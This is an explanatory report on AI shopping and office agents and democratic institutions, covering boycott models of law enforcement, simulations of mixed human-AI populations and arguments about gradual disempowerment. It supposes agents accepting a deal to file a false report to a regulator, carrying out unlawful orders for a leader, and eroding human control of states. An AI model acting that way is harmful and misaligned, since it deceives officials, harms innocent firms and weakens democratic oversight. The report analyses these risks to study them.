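# How Interacting AI Agents Affect Democratic Institutions and Social Norms

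## AI agents, norms and institutions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. In 2026 several large technology companies offered such agents to the public, and people now use them to shop, send messages and chase refunds. Most of these errands are routine, but some involve choices that laws and shared rules of conduct depend on, such as whether to turn down a job applicant because of her religion, or whether to keep buying from a firm that ignores a court order. Researchers in law, economics and computer science have begun to ask what happens when software makes very large numbers of these choices, and whether the results could change democratic institutions.

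### Agents and the people they act for

An AI agent carries out a task itself, whereas a chatbot produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. In *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, Keverenge (2026) gives the example of a subscriber who tells an agent once to monitor an internet bill. The agent can later detect a price rise and look for a better deal while the subscriber is doing something else.

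The subscriber in this example is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A family that sells its house through an estate agent is also a principal. Economists have studied for decades the problem that no contract can cover every situation an agent might meet. Hadfield and Koh (2025) apply this point to software in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey chapter for economists. A person cannot list in advance what she would prefer in every choice an AI agent might face on her behalf, so the agent has to fill the gaps. For example, someone who asks for cheap running shoes has not said whether she would buy them from a company her friends boycott.

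The same gap also exists between an agent and the company that built it. Developers train the agent towards a target that, like any contract, is incomplete. Hadfield and Koh conclude that even if an agent is clearly optimising something, nobody can be sure what it is optimising.

### Norms, conventions and institutions

A social norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people uphold by disapproving of, or refusing to deal with, those who breach it. For example, someone who jumps the queue at a bus stop breaks no law, but others will complain. A convention is an arbitrary pattern that everyone follows because others do, such as a shared name for a thing. English speakers call a certain animal a dog, but any other word would have worked. Someone who insists on a private word for it does nothing wrong, but won't be understood. The distinction between norms and conventions is not always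 clear. Which side of an escalator people stand on is arbitrary, yet in some cities people scold anyone who blocks the other side.

An institution is a lasting body or set of rules that determines what is allowed. Examples include a small-claims court that decides whether a shop owes a refund and a village custom about who may graze animals on the common.

The democratic institutions discussed here include elections, courts, government agencies, and the consultations in which an agency invites public comment before it makes a rule. They also include the everyday conduct that makes these bodies' decisions effective. A ban on smoking in restaurants, for example, works mostly because owners ask smokers to stop and other diners object if they don't. A court judgment against a builder likewise has more force if suppliers and customers think badly of a builder who won't pay. According to one theory,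 the boycott model, everyday refusals to deal with wrongdoers are what keeps laws in force.

This wider meaning matters because AI agents do not vote or sit on juries. They take part in public life mainly through their conduct as buyers, sellers, recruiters and filers of forms.

### The choices inside a commercial task

A thought experiment from 2023 shows how much of this conduct a single business task can involve. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the original Turing test, which assessed whether a machine could pass for a human in written conversation. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) argued that language models had more or less passed it and that a better test would measure what an AI can get done. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was then chief executive of a newer company, Inflection AI (Business Insider,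 *DeepMind's co-founder suggested testing an AI chatbot's ability*, 2023).

In Suleyman's test, an AI receives $100,000 and an instruction to make $1 million by selling on a retail website within a few months. It would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and warehouses, negotiate contracts and run a marketing campaign. A human would still approve various steps, open the bank account and sign the papers. Suleyman thought such a system might be as little as two years away. He also thought there should be a public conversation, and probably a pause, before anyone released one.

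He was interested in what a system like this would do to the economy. But the instruction covers only money, and many of the decisions involved in making the million are about more than money. The table lists some of them, with an example of what the instruction leaves open and whether the choice bears on a democratic value, on a policy that a legislature chose, or on neither.

| Decision | What the instruction leaves open | What the choice bears on |
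|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Whether to screen out applicants of a certain age or religion | A democratic value (equal treatment), and in most democracies a statute too |
| Pricing against rivals | Whether to settle at a competitor's high price instead of undercutting it | Legislated policy (competition law) |
| Pricing in an emergency | Whether to triple the price of bottled water after a flood | A social norm, which some legislatures have turned into law |
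| Product safety | Whether to pay for a test that would delay the launch | Legislated policy (safety standards) |
| Advertising | Whether to promise a health benefit that nobody has shown | Legislated policy (consumer protection), and the buyer's freedom to decide on true information |
| Dealings with regulators | Whether to report a defect that the agency has not noticed | Both: the policy the agency administers, and the rule of law |
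| Suppliers | Whether to keep buying from a firm that ignores a court judgment | A democratic value (the authority of courts); usually no statute obliges the buyer to stop |
| Packaging | Blue or green | Neither |

Telling the agent to obey the law would help a great deal in several rows of the table, but not in the supplier row, since a buyer who keeps trading with a firm in contempt of court typically breaks no rule. Even in the other rows, it would leave some questions open, because legislatures write laws in general terms. For example, deciding whether "supports restful sleep" on a packet of tea counts as a health claim takes judgment, and a human seller would decide partly by guessing how a regulator, a court or an annoyed customer would see it.

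Suleyman wrote that nearly everyone would eventually have access to AI agents that could run a shop, much as nearly everyone came to have a smartphone. The agents' answers would then matter to many more people than the customers of a single shop.

### How widely people used agents by late 2026

By December 2026, two consumer products had put agents that buy things and send messages into wide public use. One was Muse, which Meta's launch post of 8 September, *Introducing Muse* (2026), presented as a personal agent that helps people meet their goals and makes suggestions unprompted. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave usage figures on 21 October in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). In a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse, and about 25% of them, or roughly 2.5 million, used it on any given day. Shopping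 was the most common use. More than a quarter of users shopped with Muse, and the average purchase was above $200. These are the company's own figures, given to investors, and the shopping figure does not separate buyers from people who only browsed.

OpenAI introduced Dots, its rival to Meta Muse, in September 2026. At first only customers on a $100-a-month plan could use them. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that the company opened them to its $20 plan on 2 December. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots are also on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.

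People often make the final decision. Keverenge explains that subscribers in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. In one of OpenAI's examples, the Dot notices that a television has dropped in price but starts a refund request only after the user agrees. This kind of approval covers less than it seems to. A person who approves a pair of shoes sees the shoes and the price, but may never see which sellers the agent passed over or learn why. If the agent refused to deal with a seller, it would do so at that stage, before asking for approval.

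Agents still accounted for a very small share of commerce by value. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, relayed a *New York Times* report that Stripe, a large payment processor, had recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, the busiest shopping days of the American year. Stripe had handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the equivalent days of 2025. Agents therefore accounted for about one dollar in 2,000, although the two figures come from different years.

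Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) presents a much more enthusiastic picture of the same weekend. Forter sells fraud prevention to online shops, and it reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders on its merchant network as in the 2025 peak season. The two figures are compatible, since a large multiple of a very small number can still be small, and Muse had existed for less than three months. Public caution may also slow adoption. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) cites survey results in which 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction.

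Two other figures from Forter matter more for norms and institutions than the growth rate. In the week to 29 November, Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network, Grok (from Elon Musk's company xAI) 19% and ChatGPT 18%. Together, the three products placed 90% of agent orders, and each acts for a great many principals at once. Forter also found that 80% of agent orders that week went through a shop's ordinary web pages, where the agent browses, fills in the forms and pays much as a human customer would. The other 20% went through channels built for software.

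Purchases at this scale are probably too few to change a law or a norm by themselves, so most of the effects these figures imply are still to come. But sales are a poor guide to some other uses of agents. An email or an official form costs almost nothing to send, so agents could put pressure on a public office long before they accounted for a noticeable share of retail sales.

### How single choices add up

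An aggregate effect results from many agents' choices together and cannot be identified by studying any one agent. For example, a driver who turns into a quiet side street to avoid a jam makes a sensible choice, but when a thousand drivers do it, the side street jams as well. Hadfield and Koh make the same point about markets, where even slight differences between how humans and AI agents behave can grow large once everyone has adjusted to everyone else. They add that researchers have few tests for measuring how AI agents perform in groups.

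Such an effect can come about by three routes:

- **The same choice many times over.** Many agents, often copies of one model, lean the same way on the same question without any contact between them.
- **Influence between agents.** Agents respond to what other agents do or write, so that a pattern spreads or settles among them that none of them began with.
- **Human response.** People and organisations change their own conduct because agents are now doing part of the work, as when an office adds new hurdles after agents have swamped it with requests, a problem known as agentic flooding.

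A simple calculation shows why the concentration in Forter's figures matters for the first of these routes. Suppose that 10,000 agents each choose between two equally good suppliers. If each agent chooses independently and at random, each supplier will nearly always get between 4,900 and 5,100 orders. With more agents, the deviation from an even split shrinks as a share of all orders, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of agents. Now suppose that all 10,000 agents run on one model with a slight bias, so that each picks the first supplier 60% of the time. That supplier gets about 6,000 orders, and adding more agents does not correct the imbalance. The bias would not be noticeable from a single purchase by a single agent.

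Hadfield and Koh state the corresponding condition for prices. Prices can still reflect what people want even if agents sometimes buy the wrong thing, provided that each consumer is too small to move the market and that the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. The condition fails if agents systematically favour certain marketplaces or if an outsider learns to manipulate them. Their argument is about prices, but it extends naturally to norms. Human customers differ in how much they know and care about a supplier's record in court, so a firm that ignores judgments loses some of them. The firm would no longer lose this business if agents replaced those customers and all ran on a model that never checks court records.

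Agents can influence one another even if they do not start with a shared leaning. Hadfield and Koh point to pricing programs that, without any agreement, arrived at prices above the competitive level in both laboratory simulations and real markets. This does not make harm inevitable. A model that checked court records when shopping would penalise a firm the court had ruled against more consistently than human shoppers ever have. The court might welcome this, but anyone who thinks the ruling was wrong might be alarmed.

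Several kinds of evidence bear on whether harm can arise by any of these routes in practice. Theorists can work out what would follow if agents behaved in a given way, but not whether they do. Experiments on groups of language models (the text-producing systems on which today's agents run) can show whether an effect occurs and what triggers it, though under conditions much tidier than a real market. Experiments on people can show whether someone acts differently after handing a task to an AI or when dealing with one. Observers of deployed systems record what agents do outside the laboratory but can rarely isolate the cause. Case reports from courts and agencies establish that something has happened, but not how often it happens. For proposed remedies, the question is instead whether they would block the route by which the harm arises.

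## The theory that everyday refusals to deal keep laws in force

The boycott model is part of a wider argument about why people obey laws. Kaushik Basu, an economist at Cornell University and a former chief economist of the World Bank, thinks the usual answer, that people obey because officials will punish them if they don't, skips the difficult part. Basu points out in *Why some laws are obeyed, and some are almost ignored* that a law is only words on paper. It is puzzling that writing down a new speed limit makes drivers slow down, and just as puzzling that it makes traffic wardens chase those who don't.

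### Law as a set of beliefs

Economists who study law have traditionally assumed that police officers, tax inspectors and judges do what the law requires. In ThePrint's *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper*, Basu objected that this treats officials as robots, although they have aims of their own. In *The Republic of Beliefs*, a lecture in Helsinki, Basu (2018) described an entrepreneur who will open a coal mine if the expected revenue exceeds the cost. A ban on mining is meant to deter the entrepreneur by adding the risk of a fine. But an inspector has to decide to impose the fine, and may prefer to avoid the trouble or take a bribe. The same lecture included figures on India's public distribution system, which supplies subsidised food. About 44% of its grain failed to reach the intended recipients in 2007–8, down from 54% three years earlier.

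Basu argues that a law works through beliefs. The officer writes the ticket because she expects trouble from her superiors if she doesn't, her superiors expect trouble from a minister or a newspaper, and the driver slows down because he expects all of this. The legislature's vote doesn't enable any of them to do anything they couldn't do before. In *Prelude to Political Economy*, Basu (2003) concluded that a law is a set of beliefs, much as a social norm is, and does not change the game that citizens play. In a 2004 review of the book, the economist Robert Sugden put the point more bluntly, saying that law enforcement is itself a convention and respect for the law is itself a norm.

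Beliefs of this kind can keep a bad rule in force as easily as a good one. Basu gives the example of caste in ThePrint. A person who does not believe in caste may follow its rules for fear that others will ostracise her, and those others may ostracise her only because they fear the same treatment if they don't.

Officials still matter a good deal in this account. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast observe that law in Basu's account coordinates the people whose job is to enforce it, which presupposes that somebody has that job. They wanted to know whether law could work without such people, and history gave them some reason to think it could. Medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California, among other places, apparently kept legal order without a central body that could force anyone to obey.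 These places relied on decentralised enforcement, meaning that ordinary people decided for themselves whether to shun, criticise or stop dealing with a wrongdoer. When AI agents do people's buying, they take over some of those decisions.

### Two buyers and one seller

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) model a boycott with one seller and two buyers, A and B, who trade every period without end. The seller could be a mill that sells flour to two bakeries every month. Each bakery pays a price P before delivery, and the flour is worth more than P to it. Delivering the flour as promised costs the mill c. Sometimes the mill has a chance to save c by performing badly, for example by sending stale flour or none, and it keeps P either way. Nobody can fine the mill or make it pay compensation, so a bakery can respond only by refusing to buy for a month.

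Money next month is worth a little less than money now. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much less. With δ = 0.9, a profit of 10 next month counts as 9 today.

Each buyer has its own view of what counts as bad performance, which depends on its business and which others cannot easily work out. A buyer who never cared about packaging may start to care after reorganising its warehouse. If each bakery boycotted whenever it felt wronged, the mill could not predict what would set off a boycott, and the other bakery could not tell whether to join in. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add a classification institution, a source that everyone consults on whether an act counts as wrongful. It has no power to punish. Their examples include the English common law, the Supreme Court of the United States and the customs of a village as its elders explain them.

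Suppose the mill now has a chance to cheat one bakery. If it stays honest, it earns P − c from each bakery this month and the same from each next month, which comes to 2(P − c) + 2δ(P − c) in today's money. If it cheats, it saves c at once. Each bakery that then stays away costs it a month's profit on one customer, worth δ(P − c) today. Against a single boycotter, cheating pays if

c > δ(P − c), which rearranges to c > δP/(1 + δ).

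Against two boycotters, cheating does not pay if

c < 2δ(P − c), which rearranges to c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ).

So a joint boycott deters the mill and a lone one does not whenever

δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ).

Below this range, one bakery's refusal to buy is enough to make cheating unprofitable, so neither bakery needs the other. Above it, cheating is profitable even if both refuse. Hadfield and Weingast build their theory for cases within the range, where each bakery's protection depends on the other also refusing.

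If P = 10, δ = 0.9 and c = 5.5, the bounds are about 4.74 and 6.43, so c falls between them. The mill gains 5.5 by cheating one bakery and loses 0.9 × (10 − 5.5) = 4.05 for each boycotter.

| What the mill does | Who boycotts next month | The mill's profit over two months |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers honestly to both | Nobody | 17.10 |
| Cheats one bakery | One bakery | 18.55 |
| Cheats one bakery | Both bakeries | 14.50 |

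Now suppose that bakery B hands its buying to an AI agent that never boycotts. The mill then risks at most a boycott by A, which would lose it 4.05, less than the 5.5 it gains by cheating. It will therefore cheat either bakery whenever it gets the chance. Bakery A has lost its protection without doing anything differently, and the owner of bakery B may not know that anything has changed.

### Why a buyer would bother

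A boycott also hurts the buyer, because a bakery can't make bread to sell without flour. The boycott can't undo the bakery's loss from the stale flour, and if the mill cheated only the other bakery, this one lost nothing. Hadfield and Weingast assume that buyers have no sense of justice and no concern for one another, so they need another explanation for why a buyer would take part.

They answer that a boycott is a signal. Nobody can see directly whether a buyer still thinks the shared rules are worth defending, so she gives up a month's trade to show that she does and to keep the arrangement going. If she lets the wrong pass, the seller and the other buyer conclude that she has given up on the rules. The other buyer then has no reason to boycott alone next time, and the seller can cheat from then on.

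Suppose, to use invented figures, that the flour is worth 15 to a bakery, the price is 10, δ is 0.9, and an undeterred mill would cheat the bakery in one month out of ten. Buying from such a mill is still worth 3.5 a month on average (0.9 × 15 − 10), so a month's boycott costs the bakery 3.5. Buying from an honest mill is worth 5 a month. The difference of 1.5, every month from next month onwards, is worth 13.5 today. The boycott is therefore worthwhile if the shared rules cover everything that the bakery regards as cheating. If they cover only part of it, the gain shrinks in proportion, and below about 26% the bakery does better not to boycott. If the bakery thinks there is only an even chance that the other buyer will join in, the rules have to cover about 52%. If the other buyer is an agent that never boycotts, no set of rules makes a boycott worthwhile, so the bakery will stop boycotting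 too.

This is why Hadfield and Weingast think only certain kinds of rules can hold such an order together. The rules have to be general, because a buyer could not otherwise predict how they will apply to troubles she hasn't had yet. They have to be stable, or she could not use this year's rules to predict next year's protection. They have to be open, so that a buyer with unusual needs can make her case and hope the rules will take account of it. They also have to be impersonal, so that the answer does not depend on who is judging. No bakery would give up trade to defend rules that a rival had written for its own benefit. Legal philosophers usually defend these qualities as fair, or as limits on state power. In the boycott model, rules need these qualities because people would otherwise stop enforcing the rules.

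The same reasoning implies that the rules need to serve only those buyers whose boycott is necessary to enforce them. If A and B are rich, and a third buyer is a peasant whose business the seller can do without, rules that ignore the peasant can be stable. Hadfield and Weingast were not writing about software, but their reasoning also applies to it. People who delegate their buying to AI agents that never boycott might end up in the peasant's position, because nobody would need their support to keep the rules in force.

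### From two buyers to ten

Hadfield and Weingast's model has only two buyers. The extension to ten here is not theirs, but it uses the same calculation. If n buyers boycott for one period, the seller loses nδ(P − c), so deterring it from cheating one customer takes at least c/(δ(P − c)) boycotters. If P stays at 10 and δ at 0.9 but c rises to 8, each boycotter costs the seller 1.8, so at least five of the ten buyers must take part (8/1.8 ≈ 4.4).

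| Buyers whose agents never boycott | Buyers left to boycott | Seller's loss from the boycott | Seller's gain from cheating | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18.0 | 8.0 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 9.0 | 8.0 | No |
| 6 | 4 | 7.2 | 8.0 | Yes |

The first five buyers to delegate do no visible harm, and a researcher who studied the seller at that point would find it as honest as ever. When the sixth delegates, deterrence fails for all ten buyers, even though the sixth agent is no different from the first. The threshold also depends on the seller's profit margin, because a boycott deprives the seller of that margin. Two boycotters would be enough to deter the seller at c = 5.5, but seven would be needed at c = 8.5.

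These calculations cover only the seller's side. If there are two buyers, each knows that the boycott needs them both. But if there are ten and five are enough, each can hope that others will take part instead, so the signalling argument is much weaker. Boycotts among many buyers may therefore be less stable than the table implies, even without AI agents.

### An agent that chooses suppliers

Researchers who have applied the boycott model to AI agents use the example of a large retailer that lets an agent choose its suppliers, with instructions about price, quality and reliability. There may be thousands of suppliers and hundreds of products, so nobody can check every choice. Some of the situations the researchers describe require the agent to do more than find a good deal.

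In one of them, a local elected official sends a message urging the retailer to drop a supplier. The official may allege that the supplier broke labour rules, or he may be angry that it opposed his re-election. An agent could do harm by boycotting the supplier in this case. A boycott supports the law only if it follows the shared classification of what is wrong, and an official with a grudge does not have a court's authority to decide that. If many retailers' agents treated any message from an official as a reason to drop a supplier, officials would gain a power to punish that no legislature had given them.

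The retailer can also be the wrongdoer. Suppose a supplier has won a small-claims judgment against it, the retailer hasn't paid, and the supplier won't deliver anything more until it does. A retailer's agent that considers only stock will pay if the retailer can't do without this supplier, and ignore the judgment if the supplier can't do without the retailer. The judgment would then have the least effect when the supplier depends most on the retailer. In the boycott model, the retailer now has the chance to cheat, and its other suppliers could punish it by refusing to deal with it. But if those suppliers also use agents that keep filling its orders, the retailer loses nothing by defying the court.

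Another supplier, with a record of late deliveries, wants a new contract. In return, it offers to tell a regulator falsely that the retailer's competitor has sold unsafe products. The offer is worth money, and an agent that weighs it like a discount will accept. Besides harming the competitor, the false report would lead officials who believe it to classify an honest firm as a wrongdoer, and customers who then boycott the firm in good faith would be punishing the wrong party.

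The researchers accept that communities would settle some cases differently. One community may want agents to avoid a supplier whose salesperson insults a racial group, while another may consider the salesperson's opinions irrelevant to the contract. They conclude more generally that agents can weaken a democratic order even if developers build them for purely economic work. If agents replace human customers and do not refuse to deal with lawbreakers, people have less reason to obey democratically made laws. As a remedy, the researchers favour agents that can predict a community's judgments and help enforce them.

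The strength of this conclusion depends on how often human buyers refuse to deal with lawbreakers today. If purchasing managers rarely check court records, using an agent that never checks them changes little. The researchers offer cases and a theory, but they don't report how often such refusals happen.

### Courts, cheap punishment and leniency

In modern democracies, courts and police can make up for missing boycotts, but they have to catch more offenders or punish them much more harshly as the boycotts disappear. This limits the objection that refusals to deal are at most a supplement to state enforcement. The ten-buyer example gives a rough sense of scale. When six buyers' agents never boycott, the seller gains 8 by cheating and loses 7.2, so a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 10 would make cheating unprofitable on average. If all ten buyers used such agents, the fine would have to be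 above 80 at the same one-in-ten chance.

Basu's argument adds the difficulty that courts, too, depend on willing people. A judge's order to freeze a bank account works only because the bank's staff carry it out. If the government itself breaks the law, a court has few ways to force it to obey, so much depends on whether officials, employers and suppliers refuse to cooperate with it. Hadfield and Weingast also ask whether a legal system that relied on central punishment alone would still have general, open and stable rules. In their model, rules have these qualities because the classification institution needs ordinary people's help.

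Agents might also strengthen enforcement, since they can check a supplier's court record much faster than a person can. They would not all have to act as vigilant citizens. In the ten-buyer example with four human boycotters left, the threat would deter the seller again if each of the six agents refused to buy just 8% of the time, assuming that the seller bases its decision on its average loss.

Each refusal still burdens the agent's principal, who has to go without or buy something worse or more expensive. A principal who notices may switch to an agent that refuses fewer deals. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer who gives up trade also shows that she still supports the rules. If agents boycott only because a developer set them to, their boycotts don't show onlookers what buyers think. The rules could then appear to have support long after people had stopped believing in them.

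Tireless enforcement could also do damage. If all ten buyers' agents always boycott, the seller loses 18 for an act that gained it 8. This matters because lower courts get things wrong, sellers misread unclear rules, and a firm that has paid its debt may stay on a list of debtors. Human customers react unevenly, so the penalty tends to be heavy for acts that nearly everyone condemns and light for acts that divide opinion. Agents that all ran on one model might punish both kinds of act equally.

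In Basu's caste example, perfect enforcement would bind everyone to the caste rules permanently, whereas an agent that hired and bought without regard to caste would make those rules easier to break. An agent that never punishes violations can therefore weaken harmful rules as well as useful ones.

### When people copy machines

The mill in the boycott model calculates its profits, but people also pick up habits from those around them. Evolutionary game theorists study this process with simulated populations. Each member has a strategy for a simple game and sometimes copies another member's. A parameter called the intensity of selection sets how much success guides the copying. When it is near zero, members copy almost at random, and when it is high, they nearly always copy whoever earns more.

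In *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) mixed 100 simulated humans with varying numbers of AI agents. The players met in one-off rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can accept a loss to give the other a larger benefit. A Samaritan AI helps everyone, while a Discriminatory AI helps only those who cooperate, much like a buyer who boycotts.

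If the benefit is 2 and the cost is 1, a cooperator earns 1 from meeting either kind of AI. A defector, who gives nothing, earns 2 from a Samaritan and 0 from a Discriminatory AI. Samaritans therefore reward defection if only earnings are considered, but the simulated humans could also copy the AI agents. When the intensity of selection was low, meaning that earnings had less influence on whom players copied, Samaritans produced more cooperation than Discriminatory AI, even when there were fewer of them, because defectors kept meeting cooperators they could copy. When it was high, Discriminatory AI produced more cooperation. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), the journal version of the study, adds that, in populations where players can tell humans from AI, there is more cooperation if the human players ignore how much the AI agents earn.

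A Samaritan resembles the shopping agent that never boycotts. It does harm in the boycott model but can do good in these simulations, because only the simulations include imitation. The boycott model seems the better guide to ordinary purchases, since a person who never sees which sellers her agent dealt with or passed over has nothing to copy. The simulations also make punishment easier than it would be in a shop. Booker and colleagues note that an AI in their model loses nothing by punishing. They also assume that it reads each human's intentions perfectly.

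Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, modelled something closer to a refusal to deal. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a receiver a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the receiver turns it down. Proposers could offer 50% or 10%, and receivers accepted either any offer or only 50%. Proposers and receivers were separate groups, like employers and job applicants, with 100 simulated humans in each.

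AI receivers that refused low offers spread fairness much more effectively than AI proposers that made generous ones. At a low intensity of selection, one strict AI receiver was enough to bring humans in both roles to full fairness. At the highest intensity, it took about 58 strict receivers, and generous AI proposers had no effect on their own. This supports the boycott model's emphasis on refusal, but it also suggests that many refusers may be needed.

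Song and colleagues then tried a selective proposer, which offers 50% to receivers who would refuse anything lower and 10% to everyone else. About eight of these had the same effect as the 58. The method is hard to recommend as it stands. It pays people less if they would accept less, so an employer who used it would underpay the most desperate applicants until they learned to hold out. It also requires the AI to know in advance what each receiver will accept. Across the settings the researchers tried, full fairness prevailed in about half of cases with selective proposers, compared with roughly 88% with the simpler agents.

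One experiment gives some reason to doubt that unconditional kindness sets a strong example. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people played cooperation games with AI agents that took on selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents, which occasionally broke a promise, drew as much cooperation from people as other people did.

### What a proof of possibility leaves open

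Hadfield and Weingast proved that a legal order without police can exist under their assumptions. They did not try to explain how a community arrives at one, or why it settles on one classification institution rather than another. They also assumed that both buyers see every delivery, the price stays fixed, and a cheated customer has no other seller to turn to. In a real market, boycotts are rarer because many wrongs stay hidden, but they are also easier because a buyer can often switch sellers with little trouble.

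The evolutionary models are similarly removed from real life. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, reports that agents which favour people of good reputation can set off large-scale cooperation. The unsolved problems it lists include how to connect the models to real-world data and how to relate short experiments to much slower changes. The models assume for convenience that simulated humans copy higher earners, and nobody can tell from that assumption how fast shoppers or purchasing managers would change their habits.

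A model of this kind cannot show how many real firms obey the law because customers would otherwise refuse to deal with them. A firm that fears its regulator much more than its customers would behave the same whether people or agents did the buying. The model also cannot show whether today's agents would keep dealing with a firm that ignores a court order, since that depends on how developers train them and what their principals tell them to do. To find out whether delegation weakens the law, researchers would need to know how often buyers drop lawbreaking suppliers now, and whether they do so less often once agents do the buying.

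## Political arguments about how agents could weaken institutions

Ordinary people support their institutions by paying taxes, staffing public offices, arguing about policy and voting, as well as by refusing to deal with wrongdoers. Several political arguments consider what would happen if AI agents took over these roles or made them matter less. These arguments cover much more of public life than the boycott model, but nobody has written them as equations, so it is harder to see which assumptions each conclusion depends on.

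### Strains that democracies already face

Some scholars of democracy expect agents to do most of their harm by aggravating problems that democracies already have. They use anticipatory ethics, which means looking for the ethical problems of a new technology early enough to change its design. They ask whether a given feature of agents makes a given harm or benefit more likely, rather than trying to forecast the overall effect. They have in mind agents that can do many computer tasks about as well as a competent professional but still need people to direct them. Their definition of democracy includes elections, a real say for citizens in decisions, and freedoms such as speech and assembly, so agents could damage democracy even where elections are still held on schedule.

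The economic argument rests on the finding that rising inequality is a strong predictor of democratic decline. Voters who are doing well tend to prefer cautious leaders, while people who have lost their livelihoods have less reason to protect the existing order. If agents replaced a large share of office workers, more voters would be in that position. The scholars cite the move of American manufacturing to China after China joined the World Trade Organization as a precedent. Unemployment took more than a decade to come back down, and they think the resulting resentment helped politicians with authoritarian leanings.

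One objection is that agents will also make people better off. The scholars answer that supporters of Europe's far-right parties are discontented even though they have benefited as consumers from twenty years of new technology. A stronger objection is that people have predicted mass unemployment since the first computers, and it hasn't happened. The scholars respond that past false alarms don't rule out a real one. That is true, but their argument still depends on job losses that had not happened when they made it in 2025.

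Agents could also give large technology companies more political power. Americans earn more than $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta had a combined revenue of about $2.06 trillion in 2024. If those five companies sold agents that did people's jobs, they could double their revenue by capturing about a sixth of the wage bill. They would then have more money for lobbying and campaigns, and would set the terms on which people use agents to read, shop and deal with officials. Users could escape those terms by switching agents if good alternatives exist. According to Forter, three products placed 90% of agent orders, but the market is only a few months old and could still change.

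The scholars also worry about public debate, because an agent can post a falsehood and then defend it with arguments and sources, whereas people could often expose older bots with a simple trick. People may leave online forums if they can't tell whether anyone else there is human. The remaining strain is autocratic legalism, in which an elected leader uses legal procedures to take control of courts, universities and the press. Agents could help such a leader identify opponents by searching video, messages and official records together. Governments already do some of this with human staff and simpler software, so agents would mainly make it cheaper.

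### Obedient officials and helpful agents

Agents could also create threats with less precedent. Someone with few skills could use them to attack the computer systems behind elections or payments, though defenders can use agents too. A leader could also use agents in place of officials. A president's orders now pass through many people, some of whom object, delay or resign. If agents did this work and carried out every instruction, a leader who wanted to break the law would need far fewer willing helpers. This resembles the loss of boycotts, except that officials rather than customers would lose the power to refuse.

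Developers could build agents that refuse unlawful orders, but a company would then decide which orders to treat as unlawful, at least until a court ruled. Human officials also obstruct lawful policies that voters chose, so a more obedient administration would sometimes serve democracy. Whether such obedience did harm would depend on how well courts and legislatures controlled the people giving the orders.

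The same scholars want developers to build agents that work for citizens. Such an agent might help a person stick to her long-term plans, warn her that a chatbot is manipulating her, or advise her when a rich opponent sues to silence her. A campaign group could use agents to consult millions of members. But if every citizen had a personal agent, public offices would probably receive many more objections and appeals, which would make agentic flooding worse.

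The scholars would also keep some tasks for people. An agent that speaks for a minority at a public meeting does not give its members the experience of taking part. Voters on the losing side have more reason to accept a decision if they can see how it was made, but few people could follow how a neural network made one.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, take the concern about dependence on people much further. They argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. The argument has six steps:

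1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward results that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
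5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others. For example, firms can use economic power to shape laws, which then bring them more economic power.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or affect the outcomes that matter to them.

A government needs people to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and apply the law, and any of them can refuse. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies and automated its offices and security forces would have less reason to listen to its citizens. They could still vote, but they would have lost much of the leverage that makes governments respect votes.

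No state has yet reached this position, so the evidence comes from an analogy. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, cites research on rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or other natural resources. These states consistently have weaker democratic accountability than states that depend on broad taxation. Norway, an important exception, was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Established democracies may therefore be more resilient than the analogy implies.

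One critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that handing decisions to AI need not be bad, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI systems, which reliably do what people intend, might give people more effective control over events. But people intend different things. If a government's agents serve the president, they could make a dictatorship easier. If they serve the state as an organisation, ministers may end up signing whatever the agents produce. The objection therefore holds only if the agents are in some way accountable to the public, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that accountability to erode.

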